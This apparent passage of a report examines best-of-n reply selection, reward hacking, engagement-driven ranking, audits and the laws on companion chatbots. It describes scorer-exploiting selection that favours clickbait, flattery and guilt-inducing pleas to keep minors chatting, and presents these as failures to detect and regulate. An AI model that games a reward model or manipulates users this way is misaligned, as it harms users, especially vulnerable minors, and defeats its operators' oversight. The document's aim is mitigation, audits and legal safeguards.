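The rule's advantage over best-of-n appears when n is large. If scores run from 0 to R, the rule can't make any text more than about R/β + 1 times as likely as it is under the base model, however many candidates the system generates. Under best-of-n, that limit is n, so it rises with each added candidate. An operator who generates only four candidates has little to gain from the rule because the limit is already low.

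The tests only partly support this. On school maths problems, with the smallest of four reward models, taking the best of 8,192 answers lowered a small model's accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1% against 12.4% for the pessimistic rule. The pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192.

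Results from 2026 are mixed too. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that the pessimistic rule can do arbitrarily worse on win rate than a simpler variant, which penalises raising a text's probability beyond a set multiple of the original. The variant's guaranteed performance doesn't decline as n grows. Wachi and colleagues combined a version of the pessimistic rule with their safety filter. With the Beaver reward model, the combination kept the share of unsafe winners closer to that of random choice than best-of-n did. With Skywork, 8.7% of its winners were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for best-of-n, because it made less use of a reward model that ranked safe responses well.

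Khalaf and colleagues tested a different random rule, soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). The parameter λ controls how strongly the choice follows the scores. In one experiment, they altered the scores so that the top 5% of responses were in the wrong order. With a well-chosen λ, the soft rule beat best-of-n by about 10% in true reward from around 50 candidates onwards. In another, they trained reward models on data with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Tuning λ let the soft rule reach the peak true reward and stay there. When the scores were misleading throughout, the best λ was the one that ignored them. Tuning λ requires the same trusted judgements as tuning n.

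### Discounting unfamiliar text

Reward models tend to be least reliable on unusual text. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a way to lower the scores of such text. The researchers trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and the system subtracts a multiple of its error from the reward score. Training the network requires prompts but no human labels.

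With 512 candidates, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on school maths problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward score reached 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, so the reward model was lowering accuracy on those tasks. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty demotes a long, wrong answer that doesn't follow the required format and favours a short, correct one that does.

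Penalizing unfamiliar text is less promising against the failures seen with engagement scores. The penalty might stop a strange string of emojis, but language models often write ordinary clickbait and polite goodbyes, so these would look familiar and keep their high scores.

### Changing what the score measures

When a misleading subject line really does get more clicks, changing the score can help where changing the selection rule can't. The website could predict the share of recipients who will open the post and afterward say it was worth opening. Suppose 5% of recipients would open "You won't believe what happened" and 30% of those would say it was worth opening, while 4.6% would open "No water on Alder Street until tonight" and 80% of those would say so. The informative line would then score higher, at 3.7% to 1.5%.

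Social media companies have used non-engagement signals for years. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) summarise evidence from a workshop with people from seven platforms and from public and leaked documents. They conclude that adding measures of quality to a ranking often increases long-term retention, even when it reduces engagement at first.

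In two experiments, quality measures in ranking reduced engagement at first but increased it later. Facebook removed some of these measures for a random group of users, and removing those aimed at clickbait and ad-filled sites had the largest effect. After a month, these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more views, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

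These results come from leaked documents and company accounts, so outsiders can't check the details. They are still the most direct evidence that penalising clickbait can pay off commercially, because in both cases the long-term results were the opposite of the short-term ones.

Platforms can measure what users value by surveying a random sample on whether a post was worth their time, then training a model to predict everyone else's answers. Random sampling avoids one weakness of reactions such as hearts and thumbs, which come mostly from the few users who tend to give them. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

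Survey answers are hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If that figure held for candidate replies, choosing the one with the best predicted answer out of four would raise the survey outcome by about 0.2 standard deviations. Question wording also matters, because most people give a four or five on a five-point scale. Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention, although several platforms reported privately that some of their survey models correlated with retention.

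Facebook also trained a model to predict dislikes from actions such as pressing the X in the corner of a post. Using it in the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

To use these signals in best-of-n, an operator would need new labels. A score for the quality of a post or its publisher is useful in a feed, which compares different posts, but four subject lines for the same post would all get the same score. The operator would have to show different subject lines to different users and survey them about the line itself, for example by asking whether the post contained what the line led them to expect.

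### Keeping a control group for longer

The Facebook and YouTube results also show why short tests can mislead. A one-month test would have favoured removing Facebook's measures against clickbait. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically run a test for one or two weeks before launching a feature. Some also keep a holdout group without the new features for 6 to 12 months. Twitter kept a group on a chronological feed for years, starting in 2016.

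Best-of-n sampling makes a holdout group easy to run. Users in the group get a random candidate instead of the highest-scoring one, and everything else stays the same. Their behaviour also provides training data that the scorer hasn't filtered, much as Nextdoor's small unfiltered group does.

Holdout groups miss some effects. The experiments with chronological feeds measured effects on people reading the feed, but not on people writing for it. At Nextdoor, for instance, neighbours might start writing more dramatic posts after seeing which phrases end up in emails, and both the holdout group and everyone else would receive those posts.

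Broad effects on users are also hard to detect. Large changes to ranking have typically moved measures of wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 6,300 survey answers per group. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general wellbeing compared with a six-month holdout group. The effect on a vulnerable minority can still be larger than the average, so an operator of a companion chatbot would need to look separately at heavy users and people who were lonely at the start.

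Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms can reduce specific bad experiences, such as unwanted contact from strangers, much more easily than they can raise general wellbeing. A chatbot company might therefore learn more by asking users whether the chatbot made it hard to leave than by asking whether they are happy.

### Second scorers and audits of the winners

An independent scorer can reveal that the system is following the main scorer's errors. At Meta, a second reward model gave warning of version 12's failure, and the company now caps the win rates it aims for. The opposite results for Beaver and Skywork also show how much the choice of scorer can matter. But two scorers trained on the same clicks may make the same mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".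 A second scorer is most useful if its labels come from a different source, such as surveys or paid judges.

An audit compares the selected responses with the other candidates. Wachi and colleagues did this for safety by comparing how often selected responses were unsafe with how often randomly chosen responses that had passed the filter were unsafe. They also separated cases in which every response that passed the filter was unsafe from cases in which a safe response passed but was not selected. The first kind calls for a better filter or base model, and the second for a better scorer.

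The same audit works for flattery, guilt-inducing pleas or unsupported numbers. If a trait appears in 1% of random candidates and 2% of winners, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 2,300 texts from each group. A language model could label these cheaply, with people checking a sample. Unlike an A/B test, this audit can find a problem before users react badly, though someone still has to read conversations to spot traits worth counting.

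### What companies promise and what the law requires

A public commitment can cover selection as well as training if it names a goal. For example, OpenAI said in 2025 that it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came for. But outsiders can't see how OpenAI or any other company scores candidate responses, so such a promise is weak evidence of what a system selects for.

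Legal rules are easier to enforce, and several now mention manipulation or engagement.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applied since February 2025 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm |
| Companion-chatbot laws in 12 US states | In force in California, Hawaii and New York; the other nine start in 2027 | Disclosure and crisis support, with extra protection for minors in ten states |
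| New York's S9051B | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Twelve chatbot features for users under 18 |
| California's new child-safety laws | Signed in September 2026 | Risk assessments, independent audits and limits on chatbot sessions |

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the ten states with extra rules for minors generally require reasonable measures against emotional dependency and against manipulative or maximised engagement, such as offering points or rewards. Ranking replies by how likely a child is to answer has a similar purpose, but users can't see it, and a company could argue that it isn't the kind of feature lawmakers had in mind.

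New York's new law is more specific. Brinsa (2026) writes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the banned behaviors include flattery, simulated emotions and the use of something a child confided earlier. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users leave, to guilt them into staying. Brinsa adds that the law can apply to general-purpose assistants and that users get the child's version until they prove they are adults. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state attorney general can sue, and that penalties include shutting the chatbot down.

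These laws should apply to best-of-n in a chatbot, because they regulate how the chatbot behaves towards users. A guilt-inducing plea to a 15-year-old is the same output whether training made it common or a scorer picked it from four candidates. Connecticut's law goes further by forbidding providers from offering minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. A base model that rarely writes such replies could become a greater legal risk once a scorer favours them.

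Levy describes California's new rules as requiring developers to assess a model's risk to children and submit to an independent audit. An auditor who tests the language model without its scorer could miss selection effects and approve a system that behaves quite differently in use. To catch these effects, the auditor has to test the complete system, with the same scorer and number of candidates that users get.

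The state laws do little to protect adults from engagement tactics, and they apply only to conversational systems, which excludes Nextdoor's subject lines. The EU's ban covers people of all ages and AI systems in general, including those that select among outputs, but only if a technique materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A teasing subject line would rarely meet that standard, but a chatbot that encouraged a dependent user's self-destructive plans might.

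The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. Its questions to seven companies included how they test for harm and make money from engagement. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over safety incidents. Neither step sets a rule about how companies select replies, but the FTC, unlike outside researchers, can demand records of how a company scores and chooses them.
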